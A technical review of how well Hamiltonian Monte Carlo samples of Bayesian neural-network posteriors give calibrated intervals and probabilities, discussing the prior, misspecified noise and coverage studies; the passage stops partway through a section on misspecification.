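# Overconfidence in neural-network posteriors sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo: the roles of the prior, the noise model and multiple modes

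## How a neural-network posterior is sampled and how its intervals are tested

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights and predicts with that. The Bayesian approach averages the predictions of all the settings that are plausible given the data, weighting each by how plausible it is. The error bar on a prediction is wide where the settings disagree. The idea goes back to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still describes it as the most principled framework for attaching uncertainty to a network's predictions.

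About 95 in 100 of a network's 95% prediction intervals should contain the true value. If only 80 do, the network is overconfident, and people who rely on it will take risks they did not intend. The posterior distribution over the weights of a realistic network has no known closed form, so most practical methods replace it with something simpler. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is designed to sample from the posterior itself, and researchers use it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. But even perfect draws from a badly specified posterior give bad intervals, and HMC draws are close to perfect only if the run is long enough.

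### The model and its posterior

Write $f(x;w)$ for the output of a network with input $x$ and weights $w$. The likelihood, or noise model, gives the probability of the observed outputs for given weights. For regression, where the target is a number, the standard choice is a Gaussian centered on the network's output:

$$y \mid x, w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(x;w),\, \sigma^2\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observation noise. The analyst can fix it in advance or, as Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, does, treat it as one more unknown. For classification the network has one output per class, and the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities:

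$$P(y=k \mid x, w) = \frac{\exp f_k(x;w)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x;w)}$$

The prior is the distribution over weights before any data arrive, usually an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$ for each weight. A prior over weights is also a prior over functions. In one of Neal's examples, raising the standard deviation of the first-layer weights from 1 to 5 makes functions drawn from the prior visibly "wigglier".

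Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

For regression with a fixed $\sigma$, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

$$U(w) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i;w)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2\alpha^2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

This is the familiar training loss, squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The two standard deviations set the exchange rate between the terms: halving $\sigma$ makes the data count four times as much. An ordinary training run would stop near a minimum of $U$. The Bayesian instead averages over the whole posterior to get the posterior predictive distribution for a new output $y_*$ at input $x_*$,

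$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y_* \mid x_*, w_s)$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_S$ are draws from the posterior. The integral has no closed form for a neural network, so everything depends on getting good draws.

### One step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth published Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) in 1987 for simulations of quantum chromodynamics, and Neal later applied it to neural networks. HMC is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, in which a chain moves from one setting of the weights to the next by a random rule. The rule is chosen so that, in the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. HMC makes long, directed moves, while simpler methods of this kind propose small random changes and cover the posterior slowly.

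The standard account, *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011), starts with a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The puck's position is the weight vector $w$, and the height of the surface is $U(w)$, so probable weights lie in the valleys. The method adds an artificial momentum $r$ with one component per weight. With unit masses, the total energy is $H(w,r) = U(w) + \tfrac12 r^{\top} r$.

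Each iteration begins with a kick: the sampler draws a fresh momentum at random from a standard Gaussian. It then follows the puck. A computer cannot do this in continuous time, so the sampler takes $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\varepsilon$. One leapfrog step is half an update of the momentum, a full update of the position, and another half update of the momentum:

$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

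The gradient is the one that ordinary training computes by backpropagation, except that it uses the full dataset every time. At the end of the path, at $(w', r')$, the sampler accepts the new weights with probability

$$\min\big[1,\ \exp\big(H(w,r) - H(w',r')\big)\big]$$

If it rejects them, the chain stays where it was, and the old weights count once more in the average.

A real puck would conserve energy exactly, so every proposal would be accepted. The acceptance test is needed because the simulation's discrete steps do not quite conserve energy. Take a single weight with $U(w) = w^2/2$, starting at $w = 0$ with momentum $r = 1$, so that $H = 0.5$. One leapfrog step of size 0.3 gives $w = 0.3$, $r = 0.955$ and $H = 0.501$, so the acceptance probability is 0.999. A step of size 1.2 gives $w = 1.2$, $r = 0.28$ and $H = 0.759$, and the probability falls to 0.77. In Neal's two-dimensional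 example with strongly correlated variables, a path of 25 steps ends with an energy error of 0.41, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66.

The same trade-off applies to large networks, which need far more computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled an image classifier of the ResNet type using 512 specialized processors. The average acceptance probability was 72% at a step size of 0.00001 and 12.5% at 0.0005. Smaller steps require more gradient evaluations because the path must still be long enough to move far from its starting point. They recommend a path length of $\pi\alpha/2$, which would be a quarter of an oscillation if the posterior were a round Gaussian with the prior's standard deviation $\alpha$. This took tens of thousands of gradient evaluations per iteration. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a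 common variant, sets the path length automatically.

### Exact only in the limit

Neal shows that HMC leaves the posterior invariant, meaning that if the current weights are a draw from the posterior, the next ones are too. The proof relies on the acceptance rule and on leapfrog steps being reversible and preserving volume. It holds for any step size, so a poor step size wastes proposals but does not change the invariant distribution.

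In practice, a chain cannot start with a draw from the posterior, as that result requires, because producing such draws is the chain's purpose. It starts at random weights or at a trained network, and the influence of the starting point fades only gradually. Practitioners therefore discard an initial stretch, the burn-in, and hope it was long enough. Successive draws after that are still correlated, so a thousand of them may carry the information of far fewer independent ones. Convergence also requires that the chain can reach every region. In the one-weight example above, a path of length close to $2\pi$ returns the puck to about where it started, so the chain makes little progress however long it runs. Neal's remedy is to vary the step size or the number of steps at random. Separate high-probability regions, or modes, are harder to deal with because HMC moves locally. Gabrié (2026), in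 *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, explains that crossings become exponentially rare as the barrier between regions rises. Comparing several chains, for instance with the R-hat diagnostic, can expose some of these failures.

"Asymptotically exact" describes infinitely long runs, and actual runs are short. In his 2022 talk, Neal reported 500 iterations for an image network with 239,370 parameters. The run took 11 days on one graphics card, and he switched on the exact version of the method only after iteration 300. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that in networks the starting point and the small number of draws usually cause more error than the step size does. They would drop the strict acceptance test in large models, where it rejects too many proposals. That may well be the better use of a fixed amount of computation, but the resulting sampler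 is no longer proven to be asymptotically exact.

### Splitting the predictive variance

Suppose the draws are good. The variance of a new observation then splits into two parts by the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\big[\sigma_w^2(x_*)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{w \mid D}\big(f(x_*;w)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

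The aleatoric part is the noise variance of the observation, averaged over the posterior (the subscript allows for a network that predicts its own noise level). The epistemic part comes from uncertainty about the weights. To estimate the total predictive variance from a set of HMC draws, one adds the average of the predicted noise variances to the variance of the predicted means.

For example, suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.3 and the function values at $x_*$ vary across the draws with standard deviation 0.4. The variances add to $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$, so the total standard deviation is 0.5. If the predictive distribution is roughly Gaussian, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus $1.96 \times 0.5 = 0.98$. An interval for the function alone would be plus or minus 0.78, and only about 88% of new noisy observations would fall inside it. In a test against noisy data, that would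 look like overconfidence even though nothing is wrong with the posterior.

More data shrink the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part, so in regions with plenty of data the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the noise model. The aleatoric term is the noise as that model describes it, which may differ from the actual noise. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty a modeling convention, because the same variation can count as noise in one model and as learnable structure in a richer one. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion in detail.

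### Coverage of intervals

Coverage is the frequency with which intervals contain what they should. For neural networks there are at least three versions of it, and they can disagree. Let $C_D(x)$ be the 95% interval at input $x$ that comes from training set $D$. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, distinguish:

| Coverage | Formula | What varies |
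|---|---|---|
| For one training set | $P(Y_* \in C_D(X_*) \mid D)$ | the test points |
| Marginal | $P(Y_* \in C_D(X_*))$ | the test points and the training set |
| Conditional at an input | $P(Y_* \in C_D(X_*) \mid X_* = x)$ | the training set and the output at $x$ |

Most studies report coverage for one training set, because real data usually provide only one. With 200 independent test points and true coverage of 95%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and it also depends on the particular training set. To measure coverage over repeated training sets, Staber and Da Veiga built regression problems with a known function and known noise, and generated 500 independent training sets for each problem. For each training set, they sampled a reference posterior with three HMC chains of 200 iterations, using 10,000 leapfrog steps per iteration and discarding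 the first 100 iterations of each chain. This left 300 draws for networks of 2,651 to 20,501 weights, a small sample for a reference posterior.

Conditional coverage is the most demanding version. A method whose 95% intervals cover the outcome 100% of the time on half the inputs and 90% of the time on the other half has the correct marginal coverage, but it is overconfident on the second half. Even a model that ignores the input can achieve good marginal coverage with an interval that spans the middle 95% of all outputs. Studies therefore usually report coverage alongside the width of the intervals or the predictive log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred.

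### Calibration of class probabilities

A classifier outputs probabilities, so the test compares its confidence with its accuracy. Its confidence on an input is the probability it gives to its chosen class. If the classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots accuracy against confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

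The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps, where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 400 have average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.75, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.05$. The first group is overconfident and the second underconfident, but the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish them. Showing overconfidence therefore requires the calibration curve, or at least the signs of the gaps. Haußmann and colleagues add that the ECE depends on the choice of bins and can mask subtle failures.

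### The guarantee and its limits

Bayesian inference does come with a coverage guarantee. Suppose that nature draws the true weights $w$ from the prior and then draws the data from the likelihood with those weights. Let $C(D)$ be any region that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Then, before anyone sees the data, the probability that $C(D)$ contains the true $w$ is exactly 95%:

$$P\big(w \in C(D)\big) = \int\!\!\int_{C(D)} p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw\,dD = \int \Big[\int_{C(D)} p(w \mid D)\,dw\Big] p(D)\,dD = \int 0.95\; p(D)\,dD = 0.95$$

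The middle step uses Bayes' rule, $p(D \mid w)p(w) = p(w \mid D)p(D)$. The inner bracket is then the posterior probability of the region, which is 0.95 by construction for every dataset. The same argument applies to the function value $f(x_*;w)$ and to a new observation $y_*$, which matter more than the weights. For classification, it implies that the predictive probabilities are calibrated.

The 95% is an average over true weights, however. Write $c(w)$ for the coverage when the truth is one particular $w$ and only the data vary. The guarantee amounts to $\int c(w)\,p(w)\,dw = 0.95$, and this leaves $c(w)$ free to be high for some truths and low for others. A one-parameter case makes the point. Let the prior for $\theta$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and observe $y = \theta + \text{noise}$, also with variance 1. The posterior has mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$, so the 95% interval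 is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. For a fixed $\theta$, its coverage is:

| True $\theta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99.4% | 96.2% | 78% | 41% | 11% |

Averaged over the prior, these figures come to 95%, because the prior rarely produces a $\theta$ of 3. But when the true $\theta$ is 3, the intervals miss it more than half the time, even with a correctly specified model and an exactly computed posterior. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) prove the average-coverage theorem for particle physicists in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, and note that in some problems 95% credible intervals have zero coverage at certain true values. They consider the average result to be of academic rather than practical interest, at least for the flat priors they use.

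Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, defend average coverage as a way to judge intervals. A research team that studies many questions cares how often its intervals contain the truth overall, and average coverage is that rate, provided the prior matches how the truths actually arise. Gustafson and Greenland simulated 500,000 pairs of a true effect and a dataset, with most effects near zero and a few large. With the matching prior, 95% intervals covered the true effect 95.0% of the time and were about half as long as standard confidence intervals. A prior that made large effects too rare and too small lowered coverage to 89.8%, while one that made them too common and too large raised it to 97.3%. A wrong prior did moderate harm in that one-parameter problem, but it could do much more in a neural network, where the data barely constrain many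 directions in weight space and the prior determines the posterior along them.

For regular, correctly specified models, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the prior stops mattering as the amount of data grows. The posterior narrows to a Gaussian around the best-fitting value, and credible intervals come to agree with confidence intervals. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so the posterior over weights cannot concentrate at a single point.

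The derivation assumes that the data come from the likelihood, that the truth is typical of the prior, and that the draws represent the posterior. If any of these assumptions fails, the intervals can be too narrow. For example, the real noise may be larger than the model allows, or the sampling run may have been too short or stayed in one region. A failed assumption can also make the intervals too wide, and poor coverage on real data does not by itself show which assumption failed.

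Simulation-based calibration, introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018), isolates the sampler. The analyst draws weights from the prior, simulates data from the likelihood, runs the sampler on those data, and repeats. Pooled over many rounds, the posterior draws should reproduce the prior. Since the prior and the noise model are correct by construction, a mismatch points to the sampler or its code. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant that checks the sampler for the data actually observed, rather than for every dataset the prior makes plausible. The main drawback, which *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also identifies, is the computation needed to fit the model many times. For a network that needs 11 days per fit, a hundred rounds run one after another would take three years.

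## What measurements of HMC intervals and confidence have found

Checking a network's intervals against held-out data requires one fit, while simulation-based calibration requires many. Few researchers have run even the simpler check on HMC, and they have found both overconfidence and underconfidence. In the largest experiment, on photographs, HMC's confidence was too low. In small regression problems, its 95% intervals contained the target between 86% and 100% of the time.

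### Photographs

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to sample the posterior of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that the data would divide evenly among their processors. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 iterations of each and keeping the next 240, for 720 draws in all. Each iteration took 70,248 leapfrog steps. The run took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. Each conventionally trained network in the comparison got 500 epochs.

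HMC classified 89.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for a single conventionally trained network and 88.5% for a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks (here 50). HMC also had the best log-likelihood. The gap between HMC and ordinary training is larger than a practitioner would see, because no method in the comparison used data augmentation, such as random flips and crops of the training images. Augmentation usually raises accuracy, but the experiment left it out because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood.

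HMC tended to be underconfident, meaning its confidence was lower than its accuracy, while ordinary training was very overconfident. HMC's expected calibration error, which does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, was about the same as that of other methods that average many networks. Ordinary training had the highest error.

The individual draws behaved quite differently from their average. For some test images, the chain switched back and forth between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. Izmailov and colleagues describe nearly every draw as potentially highly overconfident, but point out that a mixture of overconfident draws can still be calibrated. The mixture can also be underconfident. Suppose 70% of the draws are almost certain that an image shows a cat, and the rest are almost certain that it doesn't. The averaged probability of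 "cat" is about 0.7. If predictions with that averaged probability are right 85% of the time, the average is underconfident even though every draw is overconfident.

Comparison with other methods suggests that the underconfidence came from the posterior itself, under the chosen prior and likelihood, rather than from the sampler. The best-calibrated predictions came from deep ensembles and from mean-field variational inference, which replaces the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, but neither matched HMC's predictions especially well. Their total variation distances from HMC were 0.115 for the ensembles and 0.136 for variational inference. This distance is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the test images. The closest approximate sampler was at a distance of 0.099, and one HMC chain differed from the other two by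 0.074. Two approximate samplers whose predictions were closer to HMC's than those of the ensembles and variational inference were also underconfident. However, the HMC chains did not agree perfectly in weight space, and sampling error may have contributed to the underconfidence.

The same team also ran HMC on a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. In a shorter run of 80 draws from one chain with a Gaussian prior, accuracy was 86.6% and the expected calibration error was 0.029. This error is small, but whether the network was overconfident or underconfident is unknown.

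These experiments date from 2021, and researchers have since mostly moved to larger networks and samplers that need less computation. Sommer and Rügamer collect recent results from networks with 11 million to 218 million sampled weights, and argue that sampling now equals or beats strong optimization methods at that scale. Most of those results are accuracies and log-likelihoods. Only Paulin and colleagues (2025) measured calibration directly, sampling a convolutional network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10. Their sampler had a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.014 for stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights visited late in a training run.

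Paulin and colleagues used a sampler called SMS-UBU rather than HMC. It computes gradients on small batches of data and has no acceptance test, so its draws come from a slightly distorted posterior. Such distortions can raise or lower confidence. In the 2021 experiment, one small-batch sampler was slightly less confident than HMC and another was slightly more so. The 2025 result shows that a sampled network of 73 million weights can be very well calibrated, but not whether the network's exact posterior would also be well calibrated.

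### Small classification problems

Toy problems allow many repetitions, which the photograph experiment could not afford. Haußmann and colleagues used the "two moons" data, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, and removed a square in the middle from the training data. They fitted a small network with 32 units per layer in five ways and averaged the results over ten random seeds, with 1,000 test points each time. Alongside the calibration error they report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better:

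| Method | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.052 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble of ten, trained to differ from one another | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| Variational inference | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| HMC | 0.032 | 0.047 |

HMC halved the calibration error of a single network, but variational inference did equally well with far less computation. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.01 for both, so the experiment cannot show which is better calibrated. Part of the remaining error of 0.032 is probably measurement noise. With 1,000 test points in ten equal bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier that is right 95% of the time in every bin would score about 0.017, because the accuracy in each bin fluctuates by chance and the measure counts every fluctuation as an error. As in the film-review test, the calibration error does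 not show whether the predictions were overconfident or underconfident.

HMC was slightly underconfident on an easy problem in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019), which compared ten less computationally demanding methods with HMC as the ground truth. The problem had two classes so far apart that every method classified all 100 test points correctly. HMC's average log-likelihood was −0.02, which corresponds to a typical probability of 98% for the correct class, while three of the other methods scored 0.00, meaning that they were practically certain. When the classes overlapped, the order reversed. Accuracy was between 81% and 86% for every method, but HMC's log-likelihood was −0.34, while one variational method fell to −2.36 because it was confidently wrong on some points.

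### Coverage in regression

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on five small regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data, with 20 random splits of each into training and test sets. HMC typically beat the alternatives on both root-mean-square error and log-likelihood. They did not measure interval coverage, although intervals should be easier to check in regression, where coverage is simple to count.

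Overly narrow intervals lower log-likelihood, but smaller errors raise it, so an overconfident method can score better than a well-calibrated one. Suppose method A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, but it predicts 0.7. Its 95% intervals cover only 83% of outcomes, and its average log-likelihood is −1.58. Method B's errors have a standard deviation of 1.3, which it predicts correctly. Its 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes, but its average log-likelihood is −1.68. A better log-likelihood is therefore not evidence of adequate coverage.

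They also ran one test in which every assumption was true. They drew a target function from the prior, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and gave the sampler the correct prior and noise level. For both chains, the true function stayed within three predictive standard deviations of the mean. This is expected from the coverage guarantee, but the check is lenient. If the stated standard deviations had been a third too small, a three-standard-deviation band would still have contained the function at about 95% of inputs.

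Coverage figures come from smaller studies. Yao and colleagues tested two regression problems using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, a standard Gaussian prior on each weight and the correct noise level. They ran HMC for 50,000 iterations, discarded 40,000 and kept every twentieth of the rest. They designed the first problem, a cubic curve, so that the prior allowed much more variation than the data showed. The second was a sine curve with growing amplitude, and they intended the prior's spread to match the data. Both training sets had a gap in the middle of the input range, with no points there for the cubic and two for the sine curve.

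Ries (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Prediction Intervals from Bayesian Neural Networks*, simulated data from a curve and checked 90% intervals for networks of 5 to 50 hidden units. Ries identifies the sampler only as Markov chain Monte Carlo, so it may not have been HMC. Hosseini and Karimi (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Nonlinear Regression*, compared HMC, NUTS and variational inference. Their network had two hidden layers of 20 units, which gave it 561 weights on the simulated problem with five inputs. They averaged over 50 repetitions of the simulation and over 30 random splits of a real dataset on buildings' heating needs.

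| Problem | Stated level | Measured coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve, HMC | 95% | 100% | 3.09 |
| Sine curve, HMC | 95% | 86% | 1.79 |
| Sandia curve, 5 hidden units | 90% | 93% | 4.8 |
| Sandia curve, 50 hidden units | 90% | 88% | 10.9 |
| Five-input simulation, HMC | 95% | 94% | 0.48 |
| Five-input simulation, NUTS | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Building data, HMC | 95% | 94% | 6.82 |
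| Building data, NUTS | 95% | 95% | 7.04 |

The 100% coverage for the cubic curve may be partly an artifact of the test data, not just a sign of underconfidence. HMC's root-mean-square error on the test points was 0.18, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. No method can predict noisy observations with a typical error that far below the noise, so the test targets were almost certainly noise-free points on the curve. Intervals that allow for noise should nearly always contain such points, and all eleven methods in the comparison scored 100%. The interval widths are more informative. Noise alone would require intervals 1.96 wide, but HMC's averaged 3.09. The excess reflects uncertainty about the function, and most of it was in the gap, where the prior allowed the function to vary and there were no data to constrain it.

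Overconfidence is clearest on the sine curve, where coverage was 86% on 200 test points. That is about six standard deviations below 95%, too far for chance in the choice of test points to explain. The shortfall would be more serious if these test targets were also noise-free. Yao and colleagues nevertheless call the model calibrated, and it did beat most of the alternatives. Variational inference with independent Gaussians, for example, covered 46%.

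The misses probably cluster in the gap, which makes up a third of the test range and held 2 of the 82 training points. If coverage was between 95% and 100% elsewhere, it was between 58% and 68% inside the gap. A correct noise level and a long HMC run did not prevent the misses. The most likely cause is the prior. The true curve was one fixed function, and it may have been untypical of the functions that a standard Gaussian on each weight produces. The average-coverage guarantee does not protect against low coverage in that case.

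The Sandia figures are harder to interpret. Ries included an "oracle", presumably intervals built from the true curve and the true noise, and its 90% intervals covered only 83% of the test points. A perfect method can fall that far short only by chance, which is more likely with a small test set. With around 70 test points, for example, seven percentage points would be two standard deviations. The difference between 93% and 88% coverage would then be within sampling error, as would the distance of either figure from 90%.

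On the training inputs, the intervals were about 3.5 wide for every network size. On the validation inputs, they widened from 4.8 with 5 hidden units to 10.9 with 50, but coverage did not improve. Adding units changes the prior over functions even when the prior on each weight stays the same. Ries concludes that choosing the architecture and prior needs a more formal procedure.

Hosseini and Karimi's results are the most reassuring. In the simulation, HMC's coverage was within one percentage point of the stated level at every level they checked from 50% to 95%, and R-hat was below 1.01 throughout. Variational inference had 93% coverage at the 95% level. Because each repetition drew new data, these results come closer to measuring marginal coverage than the single-dataset results do. However, the test was easy, with 1,000 observations, Gaussian noise of constant size and a smooth target function.

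In their abstract they go further and claim that sampling gives better calibration under complex noise, but their experiments hardly support this for networks. In the test with heavy-tailed noise, they fitted a three-parameter sine curve instead of a network, and HMC and variational inference both had 92% coverage. In the test where the noise varied with the input, they did not run HMC.

On the building data, HMC's root-mean-square error was 1.13, and its intervals extended an average of 3.41 to either side of the prediction, three times that error. If the errors were Gaussian and the intervals equally wide everywhere, coverage would be 99.7%, but the measured coverage was 94%. Either a few errors were very large or the widths varied greatly between buildings. In both cases, the intervals could have been much too wide for most buildings and too narrow for a minority.

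### Why a good test score need not mean a good posterior

Yao and colleagues designed their cubic problem to show that a method can score well on test data without approximating the posterior well, though researchers often take a good score as a sign that it has. Probabilistic backpropagation, which takes less computation than HMC, gave the same mean prediction but much narrower intervals where there was a gap in the training data. Its log-likelihood was −0.25, better than HMC's −0.42. The true curve happened to run close to the mean prediction through the gap, so the narrow intervals scored better. The posterior also gave weight to other curves that fit the same training points but depart from the mean in the gap, as it should have under that prior, and this lowered HMC's score.

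The score therefore depends on both how well the method reproduces the posterior and how well the posterior suits the problem. When HMC scores poorly, it usually makes sense to examine the prior and the likelihood before the sampler. A method that uses less compute may score well only because its errors happened to offset a bad prior. The photograph experiment fits this account, since the best-calibrated methods were not the closest to HMC.

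HMC can also get good coverage by luck. A run that explores only part of the posterior tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A prior that is too spread out has the opposite effect, so the two errors can offset each other and give coverage close to 95%. Good coverage on one problem is then no reason to expect it on the next, where the prior may fit better.

Yao and colleagues wanted test problems in which HMC's predictions were well calibrated, so that test scores would also measure how well a method that needs less computation had captured the posterior. Their sine-curve problem only partly met this goal. HMC had the lowest error, but stochastic gradient HMC, which uses small batches of data, had the same 86% coverage, with intervals 46% wider than HMC's, and a slightly better log-likelihood.

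Coverage, like log-likelihood, can be misleading on its own. In Staber and Da Veiga's benchmark, one sampler's intervals contained 95.7% of the test outcomes on the hardest problem because they were extremely wide. Its squared errors were about 20,000 times the variance of the outcomes. On the easiest problem, a Gaussian approximation called SWAG explained 99% of the variance, but its intervals contained at most 20% of the test outcomes.

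### Many training sets, and coverage at each input

Yao and colleagues measured coverage using only one training set per problem. Staber and Da Veiga tested how much coverage depends on the training set, using their 500 training sets for each of four problems. For stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, another small-batch sampler, coverage varied widely from one training set to the next. It came close to 95% on a fair share of them, although the average over all training sets was far lower. A researcher who had only one of those favorable sets would have concluded that the method worked. Similarly, the 86% coverage for HMC on the sine curve might have been higher or lower with another 82 points. For real data, Staber and Da Veiga suggest approximating the variation by resampling the one training set.

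Staber and Da Veiga do not report HMC's own coverage, although this design would have been ideal for testing it. They used HMC's draws only as a reference, to measure how far methods that need less computation were from it. Deep ensembles came closest, in both weight space and function space. On the easiest problem, where test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, ensembles had 95% coverage at the best of ten learning rates and 88% at the learning rate that gave the most accurate predictions. On two curves borrowed from Yao and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 96% and 74% for the cubic, and 94% and 82% for the sine.

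These figures are weak estimates for HMC. The method closest to HMC in a group can still give intervals that are too narrow, and the first figure in each pair is too favorable because the learning rate was chosen by coverage.

Staber and Da Veiga also computed conditional coverage for the approximate methods, but none of the studies here did so for HMC. The only signs that HMC's coverage varies between inputs are indirect, such as the estimated coverage of 58% to 68% inside the sine curve's gap and the mismatch between interval widths and errors in the building data.

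The errors also differ by type of problem. HMC was underconfident on photographs and slightly underconfident on well-separated classes. In regression, its intervals were too wide where the prior allowed more variation than the data contained and too narrow on a curve whose middle the data barely constrained. They were about right when data were plentiful and the noise was well behaved. All the regression networks with measured coverage had at most a few hundred weights, and the analysts had either supplied the correct noise level or, in the simulations, chosen noise that the Gaussian model could describe.

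## Wrong observation noise in regression

The noise level of real measurements is rarely known. If an analyst uses the wrong level, the intervals will be wrong even if HMC samples the posterior perfectly, and collecting more data does not help.

### What the assumed noise controls

The noise standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the width of the noise band through the aleatoric term $\sigma^2$ of the predictive variance. It also appears in the denominator of the squared-error term in $U(w)$, so it determines how strongly each observation affects the weights and how fast the posterior narrows as data accumulate.

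An example without a network shows both effects. An analyst has 100 observations of a constant $\theta$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the analyst assumes 0.1. With a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian centered on the sample mean, with standard deviation $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$, so the 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 0.0196. From one dataset to the next, however, the sample mean really varies with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$. The coverage is therefore

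$$P\big(|Z| < 0.0196/0.05\big) = P\big(|Z| < 0.392\big) \approx 0.30$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Intervals for new observations do no better. Their stated standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.1005$ and the real one is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.5025$. The ratio is again one fifth, and the coverage is again 30%.

The sample size cancels out of both ratios, so a million observations would give the same 30%. If the assumed standard deviation is $c$ times the real one, coverage is $P(|Z| < 1.96c)$:

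| Assumed noise ÷ real noise | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 88% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 1.25 | 98.6% |
| 2 | 99.99% |

### Curvature and the sandwich formula

The example is a special case of a theorem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens to the posterior when the data come from a distribution that the model does not contain. As the number of independent observations $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on $\theta^*$, the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true one. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the true probability to the model's. Around that point the posterior is approximately Gaussian, centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. Its variance, however, differs from the variance that $\hat\theta$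 really has across datasets:

$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{n}V^{-1}, \qquad \text{variance of } \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}$$

Both matrices are averages over the true distribution of the data, written $\mathbb{E}_0$, and both are evaluated at $\theta^*$:

$$V = -\,\mathbb{E}_0\big[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(X)\big], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_0\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(X)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(X)^{\top}\big]$$

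$V$ measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak, and $J$ measures how much the gradient of the log-likelihood actually varies between observations. Statisticians call $V^{-1}JV^{-1}$ the sandwich covariance. If the model is correct, $J$ equals $V$, the sandwich covariance reduces to $V^{-1}$, and credible intervals have the right coverage.

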